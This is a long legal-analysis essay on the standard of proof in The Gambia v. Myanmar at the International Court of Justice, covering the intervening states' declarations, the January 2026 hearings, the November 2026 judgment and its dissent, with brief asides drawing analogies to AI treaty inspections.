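Article 63 of the Court's Statute gives every other party to a treaty a right to intervene when a case raises a question about what the treaty means. An intervening state need not show that the dispute affects it. It may tell the judges how it reads the treaty, but it does not become a party to the case and may not argue about the facts. If it intervenes, the Court's interpretation binds it too.

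Eleven states used this right. The Maldives filed a declaration on 15 November 2023, and Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom filed a joint declaration the same day. Slovenia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Belgium and Ireland followed in late 2024 (Progressive Voice, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, 2025).

Myanmar objected that the six states were arguing about the standard of proof, which it said was a matter of the Court's rules of evidence, not the meaning of the Convention. The six replied that how to establish genocidal intent is inherently a question of interpreting the Convention. In *Admissibility of the Declarations of Intervention* (2024), the International Court of Justice unanimously allowed the first seven states to intervene, but only on the interpretation of the Convention. It refused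 to consider what they had written about facts or the value of "a certain category of documents", presumably the UN reports that the six had praised as especially credible. It did not say whether the standard of proof was a matter of interpretation.

Myanmar seems right about the standard of proof. The Convention does not specify how sure a court must be, and the judges had taken the requirement of "fully conclusive" evidence from *Corfu Channel*, which was not a genocide case. The rule of inference is harder to separate from the treaty, because judges can't tell whether another explanation excludes genocidal intent until they know what that intent is.

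An Opinio Juris article raised the concern that mass interventions could put collective pressure on the Court's approach to evidence and leave the two sides unequal. The danger is limited, since interveners have no vote and are bound by the Court's interpretation. Ireland, at least, made nearly identical arguments a month later in South Africa's case against Israel, according to a commentator quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Ireland files intervention in Israel genocide case*, so it was not tailoring its reading to Myanmar.

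### The joint declaration of the six states

In their *Joint Declaration of Intervention* (2023), Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom argued that the 2015 version of the only-reasonable-inference test, "read properly", could support a balanced approach. They did not ask the Court to abandon the test. They argued that because nearly every case depends on inference, too high a threshold would make findings of genocide "near-impossible" and deprive the Convention of its force.

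A test that is too strict would also weaken the duty to prevent genocide, because the Court held in 2007 that a state breaches that duty only if genocide occurs. Findings of genocide are rare, but that doesn't show that the test was too strict, since Croatia would probably have lost even on a balance of probabilities.

The six states' main proposal was that judges should first "filter out inferences that are not reasonable", then apply the test only between explanations that the evidence reasonably supports. Suppose an army says it burned a village to destroy a weapons store. If nothing in the record suggests the village held weapons, the judges should discard that explanation. If several witnesses saw weapons, the explanation stands, and the burning alone cannot prove genocidal intent, even if the judges think the army more likely aimed to destroy the group. The proposal therefore helps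 judges reject invented excuses but does little to help them reject plausible ones. The Court had already excluded unreasonable alternatives in 2015, and the six states added that an explanation needs support in the evidence.

They also wanted judges to assess all the evidence together, and they listed facts that may indicate genocidal intent even where the death toll is fairly low, including attacks on children, forced displacement and sexual violence. They argued that attacks on children make it hard to claim that the army targeted people only as a security threat. This argument is persuasive, though an army may also attack children to terrify a population into leaving.

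Their argument about sexual violence is weaker. They claimed that such violence cannot advance any military objective and is therefore compelling evidence of an intent to destroy. But they also wrote in the same declaration that it makes people flee, and emptying territory can be a military objective.

The six also argued that the test applies only when a court infers intent from a "pattern" of conduct, not when it relies on the scale and severity of the acts. An article on patterns of conduct in Just Security's *Proving Genocide* series, published just before the hearings, called their concern misplaced. In the Yugoslav cases, the applicants used similar attacks in different places to show that someone had directed them. The judges then looked at the scale and severity of the attacks to decide what the people in charge had intended. This seems the better account, since in 2015 the Court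 named the scale of the attacks among the most important factors. Exempting such evidence would also have made the test easy to avoid.

### Other aims alongside destruction

Ireland, Belgium and Congo focused instead on the risk that a court might treat any military aim as a reasonable alternative to genocidal intent, since states accused of genocide usually answer that they were fighting a war. The *Declaration of Intervention by Ireland* (2024) distinguishes between a pattern of conduct that must indicate genocidal intent, even if it also indicates other aims, and a pattern that indicates genocidal intent alone. The Court's test requires only the first, as all the judges later agreed.

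The *Declaration of Intervention of the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2024) contains the fullest support for this. The criminal tribunal for Rwanda found that the genocide of the Tutsi took place "alongside the conflict" with a rebel army. It also rejected the defence of a man who said he had joined the massacres to get rid of business competitors. The *Declaration of Intervention of the Kingdom of Belgium* (2024) adds that destroying a group may be a step towards a larger goal. Its example is Islamic State, which committed genocide against the Yazidis, a religious minority, during a campaign to establish a caliphate.

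These states were right that an aim to expel a group does not rule out an intent to destroy it. But if a wish to expel people explains everything an army did, its conduct does not show that it also wanted to destroy them. The applicant still has to point to conduct that expulsion does not explain, such as the killing of the men at Srebrenica.

### The hearings of January 2026

According to Opinio Juris, both sides accepted that the judges had to be "fully convinced" and that genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable inference, so The Gambia was not asking for a lower standard of proof. They disagreed about whether being fully convinced amounts to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Philippe Sands, counsel for The Gambia, argued that proof beyond reasonable doubt was a criminal formula from the common law, which the Court had never adopted. Myanmar's counsel called the two standards comparable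 and accused The Gambia of avoiding the criminal formula "like the plague" because its case could not meet it.

Myanmar could find support in Higgins's 2007 speech, which had also called the standards comparable. But the name of the standard probably mattered less than either side implied, because both had accepted a rule of inference from criminal trials. Under that rule, the claim fails if there is another reasonable explanation for the evidence.

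The parties' more important disagreement was over whether the violence had a reasonable explanation other than genocidal intent. Myanmar pointed out that the violence was geographically uneven and confined to short periods, which it thought fitted a counter-insurgency campaign better than a plan to exterminate. The Gambia relied on the conduct as a whole and argued that there was "no other conceivable explanation" for targeting children on such a scale.

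Opinio Juris warned that the rule of inference favours accused states in atrocity cases, because they can almost always offer another explanation, such as counter-terrorism or a loss of control over troops. That is true, but judges do not have to find the explanation reasonable. In November 2026 the Court held Myanmar responsible, as AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026).

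Myanmar also argued that the Court could place "no reliance" on the UN mission's findings, because the mission had applied a lower standard of proof. This is partly right, since the mission's conclusion that something happened could not by itself fully convince a court with a stricter standard. But the interviews and satellite images behind the conclusion still have value as evidence, and judges can weigh them for themselves, along with evidence the mission never had.

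### Do indicators of intent reverse the burden of proof?

Myanmar's most interesting objection was that The Gambia's "indicators" of genocidal intent, such as extreme brutality and sexual violence, created a presumption of that intent. Myanmar said it would then have to disprove genocidal intent, instead of The Gambia having to prove it.

The article on the burden of proof in Just Security's *Proving Genocide* series rejects the claim that indicators shift that burden to Myanmar. Indicators are evidence, and like the UN reports, they put Myanmar under tactical pressure to answer.

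One way to test the objection is to ask who loses if the judges have heard everything and remain undecided. Myanmar would lose if an indicator created a presumption, but if it is only evidence, The Gambia loses because the judges are not fully convinced. The Gambia's argument, as Just Security and Opinio Juris report it, did not require the judges to find genocide while they were still in doubt. Myanmar was right that it did not have to prove an innocent explanation, but that did not oblige the judges to supply one for it.

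Myanmar's objection would have been stronger against Belgium's proposal. Belgium proposed that a purely military objective should not rule out genocidal intent unless "fully conclusive evidence" supported it, by analogy with the standard for the charge itself. If this means only that a weak excuse does not disprove genocide, it changes nothing, since the applicant must still prove its case. If it means that judges must disregard a military explanation that is plausible but unproven, then an accused state loses unless it can prove its innocence to the highest standard, which would reverse the burden of proof. Belgium's analogy fails because the applicant must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so the respondent can win by leaving a reasonable doubt.

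A better criticism of the indicators is that some of them may not distinguish genocide from expulsion very well. To take an invented example, armies trying to destroy a group might commit mass rape in nine campaigns out of ten, and armies trying to expel a group might do so in six out of ten. Evidence of mass rape would then favour destruction by only three to two. A long list of atrocities can therefore leave the question of intent open. The weight of each item depends on how much harder it is to explain without an intent to destroy, and several weak items may add little if they all have the same cause.

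### Lower proof, looser inference or broader intent

Governments and commentators often treated three different requests as one. A lower standard of proof would let judges find genocide with less certainty. A looser rule of inference would let them disregard more competing explanations. A broader definition of intent would change what the applicant has to prove without changing how sure the judges must be. States drafting an AI agreement could likewise decide separately how sure inspectors must be, whether they may infer a dangerous ability from partial successes, and how broadly to define that ability.

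Ireland asked the Court to be open to the lower standard of deciding on "the balance of the evidence", and noted that the UN's draft articles on state responsibility set no higher standard for the gravest breaches. The articles are weak support because they cover when a state is responsible, not how a court establishes the facts. Ireland also kept the only-reasonable-inference test, which would undo much of the change. A claimant whose case was 70 per cent likely to be true would still lose if a reasonable alternative accounted for the other 30 per cent.

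The six states and Congo wanted a more lenient reading of the rule of inference, but neither proposed letting judges adopt whichever explanation was most likely. Congo argued that an alternative explanation must be reasonable on the facts, not merely possible, and noted that Myanmar's own counsel had referred to "reasonable" alternatives in 2019. Congo said it wanted to avoid "too high a standard of proof", although its proposals concerned inference. Belgium went further and demanded conclusive proof of a military explanation.

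Ireland also asked for a broader definition of intent. It argued that a person commits genocide, whatever their purpose, if they know or should know that their acts will probably destroy the group or contribute to its destruction, and go ahead anyway. It cited the fact that the Convention's drafters changed "with the purpose of" to "with the intent to" and voted down a proposal to restore "purpose". For states, it would look for a policy or plan instead of specific intent "in the criminal sense".

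Ireland's definition would have been the most radical of the three changes. In the Yugoslav cases, the Court did not infer genocidal intent where the aim was to expel the group. Under Ireland's definition, that aim would not rule out genocidal intent if the leaders should have foreseen that expulsion would destroy the group. The drafting history may show that intent can include knowing that a result is likely, but that is far from showing that it includes what someone merely should have known. Belgium took the narrower view that the perpetrator must aim to destroy the group.

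The confusion also appears in commentary. In *Ireland, Israel and international law*, Forde reports that Ireland's foreign minister promised to argue for a broader interpretation of genocide, then writes that, to constitute genocide, the intent must be the only reasonable inference from the facts. But that is a rule about proof, and genocide can occur even if nobody can prove it.

Deen-Racsmány writes in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* that none of the interveners challenged the meaning of "destroy". Both parties accepted that it means physical or biological destruction, so an intent to break up a community and its way of life is not enough. Deen-Racsmány urged the Court to reconsider. She argued that it had copied this narrow meaning from criminal tribunals, which must read crimes strictly to be fair to defendants, whereas a court interpreting a treaty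 between states need not. The definition affected the relevance of the UN mission's conclusion that Myanmar's forces used sexual violence partly to weaken the social cohesion of the Rohingya. That conclusion was at most indirect evidence of genocidal intent on the accepted meaning, but would bear directly on it if "destroy" were read more widely.

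## The Gambia v. Myanmar: the judgment of November 2026

The Court gave judgment on 19 November 2026, almost ten months after the hearings. It was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's security forces had set out in 2017 to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population, and it held Myanmar responsible for genocide by nine votes to six. Six judges signed a joint dissent: Vice-President Sebutinde, Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte, and Claus Kress, whom Myanmar chose for the case. Navi Pillay, whom The Gambia chose, voted with the majority, so the elected judges split eight to five. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, wrote the same day in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court rarely divides so heavily and works hard for consensus in cases of this importance.

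The majority accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 people died, and found that Myanmar had partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages. It concluded that Myanmar's forces "intentionally killed members of the protected group on a large scale", including by burning people in their houses (quoted in deHahn, 2026, *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*). The Court ordered Myanmar to make it safe for displaced Rohingya to return, to restore or replace their property, and to compensate them for any remaining losses. Myanmar must report on its progress within two years. Its government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" (AFP, 2026, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*).

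The Court also ruled on four other alleged breaches of the Genocide Convention. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* gives the votes:

| Alleged breach | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Committing genocide | Breach | 9 to 6 |
| Failing to prevent genocide | Breach | 9 to 6 |
| Failing to punish those responsible | Breach | 11 to 4 |
| Failing to pass the laws the Convention requires | Breach | 14 to 1 |
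| Directly and publicly inciting private persons to genocide | No breach | 14 to 1 |

The Gambia also lost part of its main claim. It had alleged four kinds of genocidal act, and the Court found that one of them, imposing measures to prevent births, "had not been conclusively proved", in the guide's words. The judges had examined Myanmar's restrictions on Rohingya marriages and births, so they did not reject this allegation for a total lack of evidence. These defeats suggest that the high standard still somewhat constrained the judges who found genocide.

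### The standard of proof and Judge Charlesworth's objection

In paragraph 80 the Court affirmed that a charge of genocide requires "fully conclusive" evidence, and that the required certainty depends on how serious the allegation is. Both parties had accepted this at the hearings, but Judge Hilary Charlesworth, a member of the majority, had not. Milanovic recounts in the second part of *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that she invited her colleagues to take a different course, and that they declined.

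Milanovic disagrees with Charlesworth about whether the standard applies only to genocide. He thinks it would apply equally to crimes against humanity and war crimes, since the Court has never confined it to genocide. The wording of the 2007 formula supports him, because it refers to "charges of exceptional gravity" in general. The Court's practice gives him less support, since in 2005 it held Uganda responsible for killing and torturing civilians in Congo without mentioning exceptional gravity.

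The disagreement matters for gravity scaling. If the standard applies only to genocide, it depends on the name of the charge rather than the harm, because a crime against humanity can kill more people than a genocide. A state accused of murdering a hundred thousand political opponents, who are not a protected group under the Convention, could face a lower standard than a state accused of destroying a small religious minority. If Milanovic is right, the scaling is at least coherent, but the Court has applied it erratically.

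He also thinks that in the Yugoslav cases "fully conclusive" evidence was indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the judges avoided that phrase only because of its association with criminal trials. Higgins had said much the same in 2007. The two sides had argued this point in January, and Myanmar seems to have had the stronger argument, although it lost the case.

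Charlesworth's doubts about the standard do not undermine the result. Even if she had voted for the finding only because she privately applied a lower standard, eight of the fifteen judges would still have been fully convinced.

### UN investigators in place of a criminal tribunal

The judges had no criminal tribunal's findings to draw on and heard only five people in person, so they had to get most of the facts from documents. The ICJ devoted two paragraphs to how to weigh the oral testimony, eight to written statements, and twenty-four to fact-finding by third parties, mainly two UN bodies.

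The earlier body, the fact-finding mission, reported what it had "reasonable grounds to believe". Investigators often use this standard when the next step is further inquiry, and it is well below what the Court required. The Court said the difference called for some caution, but it found the mission's methods rigorous and, according to Milanovic, considered its work on the whole even more credible than similar sources it had relied on before.

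The Court's position is sound, because the evidence behind a report can be stronger than the standard its author applied. Several pieces of evidence can also be conclusive together when none is conclusive alone. Suppose a court begins with even odds on whether soldiers massacred the people of a village. It has three pieces of evidence, and a massacre would make each one three times as likely to exist. One piece raises the probability to 75 per cent, and all three raise it to about 96 per cent if they are independent. A body that makes trigger findings about AI could combine several inconclusive tests in the same way, as long as the tests do not share a flaw.

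It was hard to treat the two UN bodies as independent sources, because the second, the investigative mechanism (IIMM), took over the mission's files when the mission ended in 2019. Myanmar had kept the mission out, so testimony came largely from refugees in Bangladesh. Where the two bodies relied on the same witnesses, their agreement adds little, as the Court had warned in the Nicaragua case about reports that share one source. Satellite images of burned villages are a better check because they do not depend on anyone's memory.

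The Court gave the IIMM's reports "considerable weight", in Milanovic's words, because the mechanism had assessed its evidence by the criminal standard. The reports still deserve less weight than facts the ICTY found beyond reasonable doubt, because the mechanism's investigators heard no defence, while ICTY judges ruled after defence lawyers had cross-examined the witnesses. But the reports deserve more weight than a prosecutor's indictments, which the Court ignored in 2015, because they contain the evidence as well as the accusation.

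Milanovic finds nothing very novel in how the Court treated either body. He may be right about the rules, but the absence of a tribunal still changed the case. In 2007 and 2015, the ICTY's acquittals and the charges its prosecutor had not brought counted against Bosnia and Croatia. Myanmar had no acquittals of its generals to cite. Milanovic also observes that the earlier judges had an obvious incentive to remain consistent with the ICTY. In 2026 the judges had no such tribunal's decisions to consider.

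As Milanovic reads them, the dissenters thought that even if all the evidence were fully proven, genocidal intent would not be the only reasonable inference. The judges did not divide over the reliability of the UN reports, so a critic who objects that the Court convicted Myanmar on reports written to a lower standard is attacking the part of the judgment that mattered least to the outcome.

### Myanmar's refusal to cooperate

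The Court treated Myanmar's non-cooperation as a question of proof, under a separate heading (paragraphs 128 to 131). In 2007 it had said only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion about the blacked-out minutes. Myanmar's record was also worse than Serbia's in one respect, because Myanmar had shut out the UN investigators altogether. According to Courthouse News, the Court had ordered Myanmar in 2020 to preserve evidence.

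The majority rightly did not include non-cooperation among the factors from which it inferred genocidal intent. A state's refusal to admit investigators is a good reason to accept indirect evidence, as the Court had done in *Corfu Channel*, because the state itself has made direct evidence unavailable. But the refusal is very weak evidence of intent, since a government that had driven out a minority would have as much reason to keep investigators away as one that had tried to exterminate it. Similarly, an AI developer that refuses an inspection probably has something to hide, but the refusal does not show which dangerous ability its system has, or whether it has one.

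### The factors that pointed to intent

Green (2026), in *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, notes that the Court had no express evidence of an intent to destroy the Rohingya, so it had to look at what happened. The Court closely examined events in three villages (Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu) and more briefly in seven other places, then considered what the operations had in common. After deciding what it means to destroy a group "in part", it went through four sets of factors.

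The first was the general context, which included discriminatory laws, earlier military operations against the Rohingya, their forcible displacement, and hate speech. The Court traced the hate speech to the army's commander, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, to the army more widely, and to a military network on Facebook. It held that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide, but it could still use the speech as evidence, because contemptuous language can reveal an attitude without calling on anyone to kill.

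Context of this kind is good evidence of hostility, but it does little to distinguish genocide from expulsion, because a government that wants a minority gone will also discriminate against it, insult it and send soldiers into its villages. Forcible displacement is the most awkward item, since the majority counted it as a sign of genocidal intent and the dissenters offered it as the alternative to that intent. The Court had accepted in 2015 that expulsion alongside killings can be a sign of genocidal intent, but it can hardly weigh much in a case where expulsion is the rival explanation.

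Selective targeting came next. The forces singled out Rohingya villages and victims, and the Court found "a deliberate, organized process of destroying Rohingya villages and farmland", followed by new buildings, security bases and the settlement of other ethnic groups on the land. A government that wanted to prevent people from coming back would raze their houses and give their land to others, so Green seems wrong to argue that not even a policy of ethnic cleansing would explain this. The finding damages Myanmar's claim that it was fighting insurgents, but it supports expulsion at least as well as genocide.

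The Court put sexual violence and the targeting of children in a third category, acts that violate the foundations of the Rohingya as a group. Those foundations could be physical or social. Killing children and injuring women so that they cannot have more may prevent a group from physically surviving. Rape may also break up families and communities, but that is not physical destruction, the only kind that both parties accepted as genocide. The dissenters accused the majority of reading "destruction" a little more flexibly than before, and such a reading would matter most for this third category. Milanovic, in the first part of his two-part article, finds "a bit of interpretative loosening" but no change in the definition of intent.

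The last group was the systematic nature and scale of the conduct. The death toll of at least 10,000 distinguishes the case from Croatia's less sharply than one might expect. It is about 1.4 per cent of the Rohingya who died or fled to Bangladesh in 2017, and a smaller share if those who stayed are included. Croatia's figures were about 0.7 per cent of the targeted population, which the Court called small, compared with about a fifth at Srebrenica. The estimate for the Rohingya is a minimum, so the true share may be higher. Still, the majority could not have relied on the death toll alone, and had to rely heavily on how people died.

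### Testing the other explanations

The majority then turned to the only-reasonable-inference test (paragraphs 438 to 443) and to whether anything else explained Myanmar's conduct (444 to 468). It held that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but that it can exist alongside other intents. Milanovic considers this the judgment's most important clarification and finds it "frankly astonishing" how much confusion there had been about it.

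Proof of another aim therefore neither defeats the charge nor helps to prove it. Judges who find that an army wanted to expel a group still need evidence that it also wanted to destroy the group. Klamberg argues that courts should for this reason ask first whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation, and then whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

Myanmar explained its operations as counter-terrorism. The Court accepted that a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, had attacked police and army posts, which gave the explanation some support. But the judges found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". For instance, they found that the security forces "systematically shot at Rohingya as they were fleeing". Milanovic adds that the great majority of the killings were of people already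 in the army's power, rather than people who died in fighting. This matters because the Court also held that a killing can be an act of genocide even if the laws of war permitted it. In a case about air strikes, an army could point to military targets to explain its aims, but Myanmar could not explain the killing of captives that way.

The dissenters found forced displacement and collective punishment to be reasonable alternative explanations for Myanmar's conduct, and did not rely on lawful counter-terrorism either. Both alternatives are themselves grave wrongs. But the Court had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention, so it could not have held Myanmar responsible for those wrongs instead.

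Forced displacement explains the burned villages, the resettlement and most of the terror. It explains less well why soldiers shot people who were already leaving. An army that only wants people to go has little reason to kill them on the way out, unless it means to frighten them out of ever returning. Displacement also explains less well what happened to the captives, whom the soldiers could have driven across the border with everyone else. At Srebrenica, the killing of men whom the army could have expelled convinced both the ICTY and the ICJ of genocidal intent.

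Collective punishment explains those killings better. Soldiers who blamed all Rohingya for the attacks on their posts might well have murdered captives and shot at people fleeing. But punishment is a motive, and an army can destroy part of a group to punish it. The explanation excludes genocide only if the army wanted to make the Rohingya suffer without wanting to destroy them. That distinction becomes harder to maintain the more people the army killed, including children.

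On this evidence, an intent to destroy seems more likely than either alternative alone. But the two alternatives could both be true, which is a difficulty for the majority. A government that wanted to expel the Rohingya, using an army that wanted revenge, would have produced most of what the Court found. One can think this explanation less likely than genocide and still hesitate to call it unreasonable.

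### The charge that the old test survives only in words

The joint dissent centres on that hesitation. As Milanovic summarises it, the dissenters complain that the majority repeated the tests from the Bosnian and Croatian cases, but that its loyalty to them was at times "skin-deep". The majority said that genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable inference, then relied on factors that blur the difference between genocide and forcible displacement or persecution. The dissenters include the judges who had sat on those earlier cases. Their view of what the tests used to require deserves weight, though they also had their own earlier votes to defend.

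Commentators mostly accept that something changed, but they disagree about what changed and whether the change is regrettable. After reading the separate opinions, Milanovic concluded that the Court kept both the high standard of proof and the strict test for inference, while its overall assessment of the evidence was "substantially more flexible than it was in the past". He thinks the dissenters' criticism has some validity as a description, but he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole and leaves open whether he would have decided the same way. He sees good reasons on both sides, and thinks that which ones persuade a judge depends partly on prior commitments that nobody can entirely escape.

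Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are more critical. They believe the Court's new approach makes it hard to tell ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity and genocide apart, and that this will not necessarily strengthen the protection the Convention gives. Their worry is reasonable, because if most violent expulsions count as genocide, governments learn less from the word about what they are supposed to prevent. The opposite worry is that a strict line protects a state whose army committed both expulsion and genocide but left no written record of the genocide. Milanovic would dispute part of their description, because he thinks the Court did not expand the definition of genocide, or at least not beyond reasonable interpretation.

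In Klamberg's account, the judges instead shared a rule and differed, as judges ordinarily do, over which inferences the evidence permitted. But his call for a method implies a criticism of both camps. If fifteen judges can apply the same rule to the same record and split nine to six, the rule's wording does little to determine the result.

If the Court had applied its 2026 approach to the earlier cases, Croatia would probably still have lost. The forces that took Vukovar evacuated many civilians and sent captured fighters to prison, whereas Myanmar's forces shot at people who were fleeing. The camps and towns of Bosnia in 1992 are a harder comparison. There the Court accepted that the killing was massive but declined to infer genocidal intent, because expulsion could explain the pattern. Much of that reasoning would also have applied to northern Rakhine. Milanovic thinks people can reasonably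 disagree about whether the Yugoslav cases would have come out differently, and the ICTY's acquittals would certainly have remained an obstacle for Bosnia. But it is hard to read the Bosnia and Myanmar judgments together and believe that the judges were equally willing to entertain expulsion as an explanation.

So the Court kept its standard of proof but changed how it applied it. The change lay in how it read the word "reasonable", which it had left undefined in 2015. Judges who discard an explanation merely because it is the less convincing one are applying something close to a balance of probabilities, even if they say they are fully convinced. There is no proof that the majority did this, and it may have found the evidence overwhelming. The six states that intervened to ask for a stricter filter on "reasonable" explanations had understood that a high standard constrains judges less than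 its language suggests if this word is left open.

The Court's voting rule made the standard weaker still. Only a majority of the judges had to be fully convinced, and six of the fifteen thought there was another reasonable explanation. An English jury can convict only if at least ten of its twelve members agree, so a jury split in the same proportions as the Court could not convict, although its jurors apply what Milanovic regards as practically the same standard. States that write a standard of proof into an AI agreement would also need to set the size of the majority, because a panel that can halt training by a one-vote majority gives less protection against error than the standard alone would suggest.

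### Preventing, investigating and punishing

Milanovic believes the Court clearly departed from its earlier case law on one matter, the duty to prevent genocide. The departure concerns what a state must do, not the standard of proof for finding that it failed to do it.

The Court found that Myanmar breached its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to hold back civilians who joined its forces' attacks. In 2007 the Court had applied this duty to Serbia, which had influence over an army across the border that was not its own, whereas Myanmar's own soldiers were committing the genocide. The finding matters even against a state that committed genocide itself, because it covers the acts of other people. To hold Myanmar responsible for what the civilians did, The Gambia would have had to show that they acted on the state's instructions or under its control, which Bosnia had failed to show in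 its case against Serbia. To prove a failure to prevent genocide, The Gambia only had to show that Myanmar stood by. A government could breach a similar duty in an AI agreement by letting a private developer train a dangerous system, even if no one could prove that the government directed the developer.

The six dissenters could not join this finding, and the vote on it exactly matches the vote on genocide. Eleven judges, however, held that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, so at least two of the judges who were not convinced of genocide must have voted for that finding. They were presumably relying on the duty to investigate, which the Court treated separately from the duty to prosecute. A state can be obliged to investigate serious allegations before anybody has established that they are true. The Court took a similar view in 2024 of Russia's duty to investigate the financing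 of terrorism. The order against Myanmar likewise requires it to investigate, and to prosecute only if the results warrant it.

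## Why a graver charge might need stronger proof

The Court has required "fully conclusive" evidence in three genocide cases, and in 2026 it declined Judge Charlesworth's invitation to depart from that standard. It has never explained why a graver charge should need stronger proof. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* observes that in the Yugoslav cases the judges emphasised the stigma of a genocide finding, which suggests they cared more about the consequences for the accused state than about other interests in the proceedings.

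### Stigma

Myanmar's government openly made the argument from stigma. Buaras reports in *Myanmar accused of genocide against Rohingya Muslim minority* that Ko Ko Hlaing, the minister who represented Myanmar at the hearings, told the judges that losing the case would leave "an indelible stain" on the country and its people. Days earlier, Myanmar's *Press Release by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) had called it the government's duty to "defend the honour of the country".

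The comparison with a criminal conviction has some force. A conviction expresses condemnation as well as authorising punishment, and English courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt even for offences that carry only a fine. So Judge Cançado Trindade's argument in the Croatian case, that states pay compensation and don't go to prison, does not fully answer the comparison.

But a conviction condemns the person who committed the crime, whereas the stain that Ko Ko Hlaing described would also fall on people in Myanmar who opposed the operations, and on children born since. Ecer argued for caution in 1949 on similar grounds, because a mistaken judgment against a state could harm thousands of people, but this is at least as good a reason to reject the comparison with a conviction. The Court held a state responsible, and nobody should read that as a verdict on more than fifty million people.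 The judges can prevent that misreading by explaining whom they blame, without making genocide harder to prove.

In 1976 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, provisionally adopted a draft article on "international crimes" of states, including genocide, aggression, slavery and massive pollution of the seas. Critics objected that no court could try or punish a state as it would a person. The Commission eventually dropped the category, and its final articles of 2001 refer instead to serious breaches of peremptory norms, which are rules that states cannot set aside even by agreement. Other states must cooperate to end such a breach and must not recognise or help maintain the resulting situation, but nobody punishes the state responsible. In 2007 the ICJ likewise wrote that a state's responsibility under the Genocide Convention is not criminal.

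The change weakens the case for borrowing a standard of proof from criminal trials, but doesn't defeat it. The Commission stopped calling the gravest wrongs crimes but kept a special category for them, and its articles do not deal with proof. Public condemnation also doesn't depend on the legal label, since someone who reads that Myanmar committed genocide is unlikely to ask whether lawyers class it as a crime or a serious breach.

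A bigger problem with the argument is that stigma is unjust only if the finding is wrong, because a state that committed genocide deserves the resulting reputation. The argument is therefore about false positives, but false negatives can also cause undeserved stigma. When the evidence against Serbia fell short in 2007, press reports described Serbia as cleared. Survivors who have said that someone tried to destroy their people may then look as if they exaggerated.

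A high standard may even add to the stigma. It is harder for a government to dismiss a finding by judges who were "fully convinced" than one by judges who thought genocide slightly more likely than not. The effect is probably small, since most people who hear of a judgment never learn what standard the judges applied.

### Rarity and the starting probability

Another common argument is that grave wrongs are rare. Most governments never try to destroy a people, so a judge should want better evidence before believing that one did. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't justify raising the standard of proof.

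Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows why a graver charge might need stronger proof. The odds that a claim is true after hearing the evidence equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence would be if the claim were true as if it were false. Suppose that one complaint in five about border incidents is true, so the odds start at 1 to 4. Evidence that is more than four times as likely if the complaint is true as if it is false makes the complaint more probable than not. If only one accusation of genocide in a hundred is true, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely if the accusation is true. Judges who apply the balance of probabilities in both cases therefore need far stronger evidence of genocide.

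If the judges also raise the standard to 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, the evidence must be 1,881 times more likely if the charge is true than if it is false. Rarity can't justify the higher standard, because the judges have already allowed for it in the starting odds, though there may be other good reasons to require 95 per cent. New Zealand's Supreme Court reasoned in much this way in its 2008 case on professional discipline, and English courts have reasoned similarly.

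Graver wrongs are also not always rarer. Armies at war unlawfully kill civilians far more often than governments seize each other's embassies, though the killings are graver.

The starting probability also changes as a case proceeds. Once judges are satisfied that soldiers killed thousands of civilians from one minority, the better comparison is with other armies that have carried out massacres on that scale, rather than with governments in general. Genocidal intent must be much more common among those armies. If it were present in one such campaign in four, the odds would start at 1 to 3. Evidence of intent would then have to be just over three times as likely if the intent existed as if it did not to meet the balance of probabilities, and 57 times as likely to reach 95 per cent.

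These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often massacres are genocidal. Expulsion may well be the more common aim, so the rarity of genocide still matters after a party has proved the killings. But it matters much less than it did before they were proved, and it still affects only the starting odds.

The same goes for evidence that genocide did not happen. Myanmar's lead counsel, Staker (2026), pointed out in his opening address, *First Speech of Mr Christopher Staker*, that nobody had alleged harm to the 126,000 Rohingya living in camps in Rakhine State, although they would have been "an easy target in any genocidal campaign". Judges can take full account of this by treating genocide as less probable, so they don't need to raise the standard of proof as well.

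### Agreement with criminal courts

A state acts only through people. If a criminal court doubted the intent of the generals who planned an operation and acquitted them, it would seem strange for the ICJ to find on the same evidence that their state had committed genocide. A shared standard of proof makes such conflicting rulings less likely. Staker told the judges that the Court's standard was already "effectively the same" as the criminal one, and that "[n]o higher standard could apply".

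National legal systems tolerate this kind of clash. In 1995 a Californian jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 another jury found him liable in a civil suit over the same killings. The verdicts are compatible because the first jury had to be sure of his guilt to convict him, while the second only had to find that he more likely than not did it. The civil court kept its usual standard even though the allegation was murder.

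Even under a shared standard of proof, findings about a state and about individuals could differ. Gaja cites a UN inquiry into the violence in Darfur, which reported in 2005 that Sudan's government had no intent to destroy an ethnic group but that individual soldiers or militiamen might have. A state's intent can also be provable when no single official's is, because only the conduct of many officials together reveals a policy.

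The ICJ and the criminal tribunals can use the same definition of genocide with different standards of proof, so The Gambia could consistently contest the criminal standard and still cite the tribunals on other points. The Standard's *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal intent to destroy* remarks that it did so without explanation.

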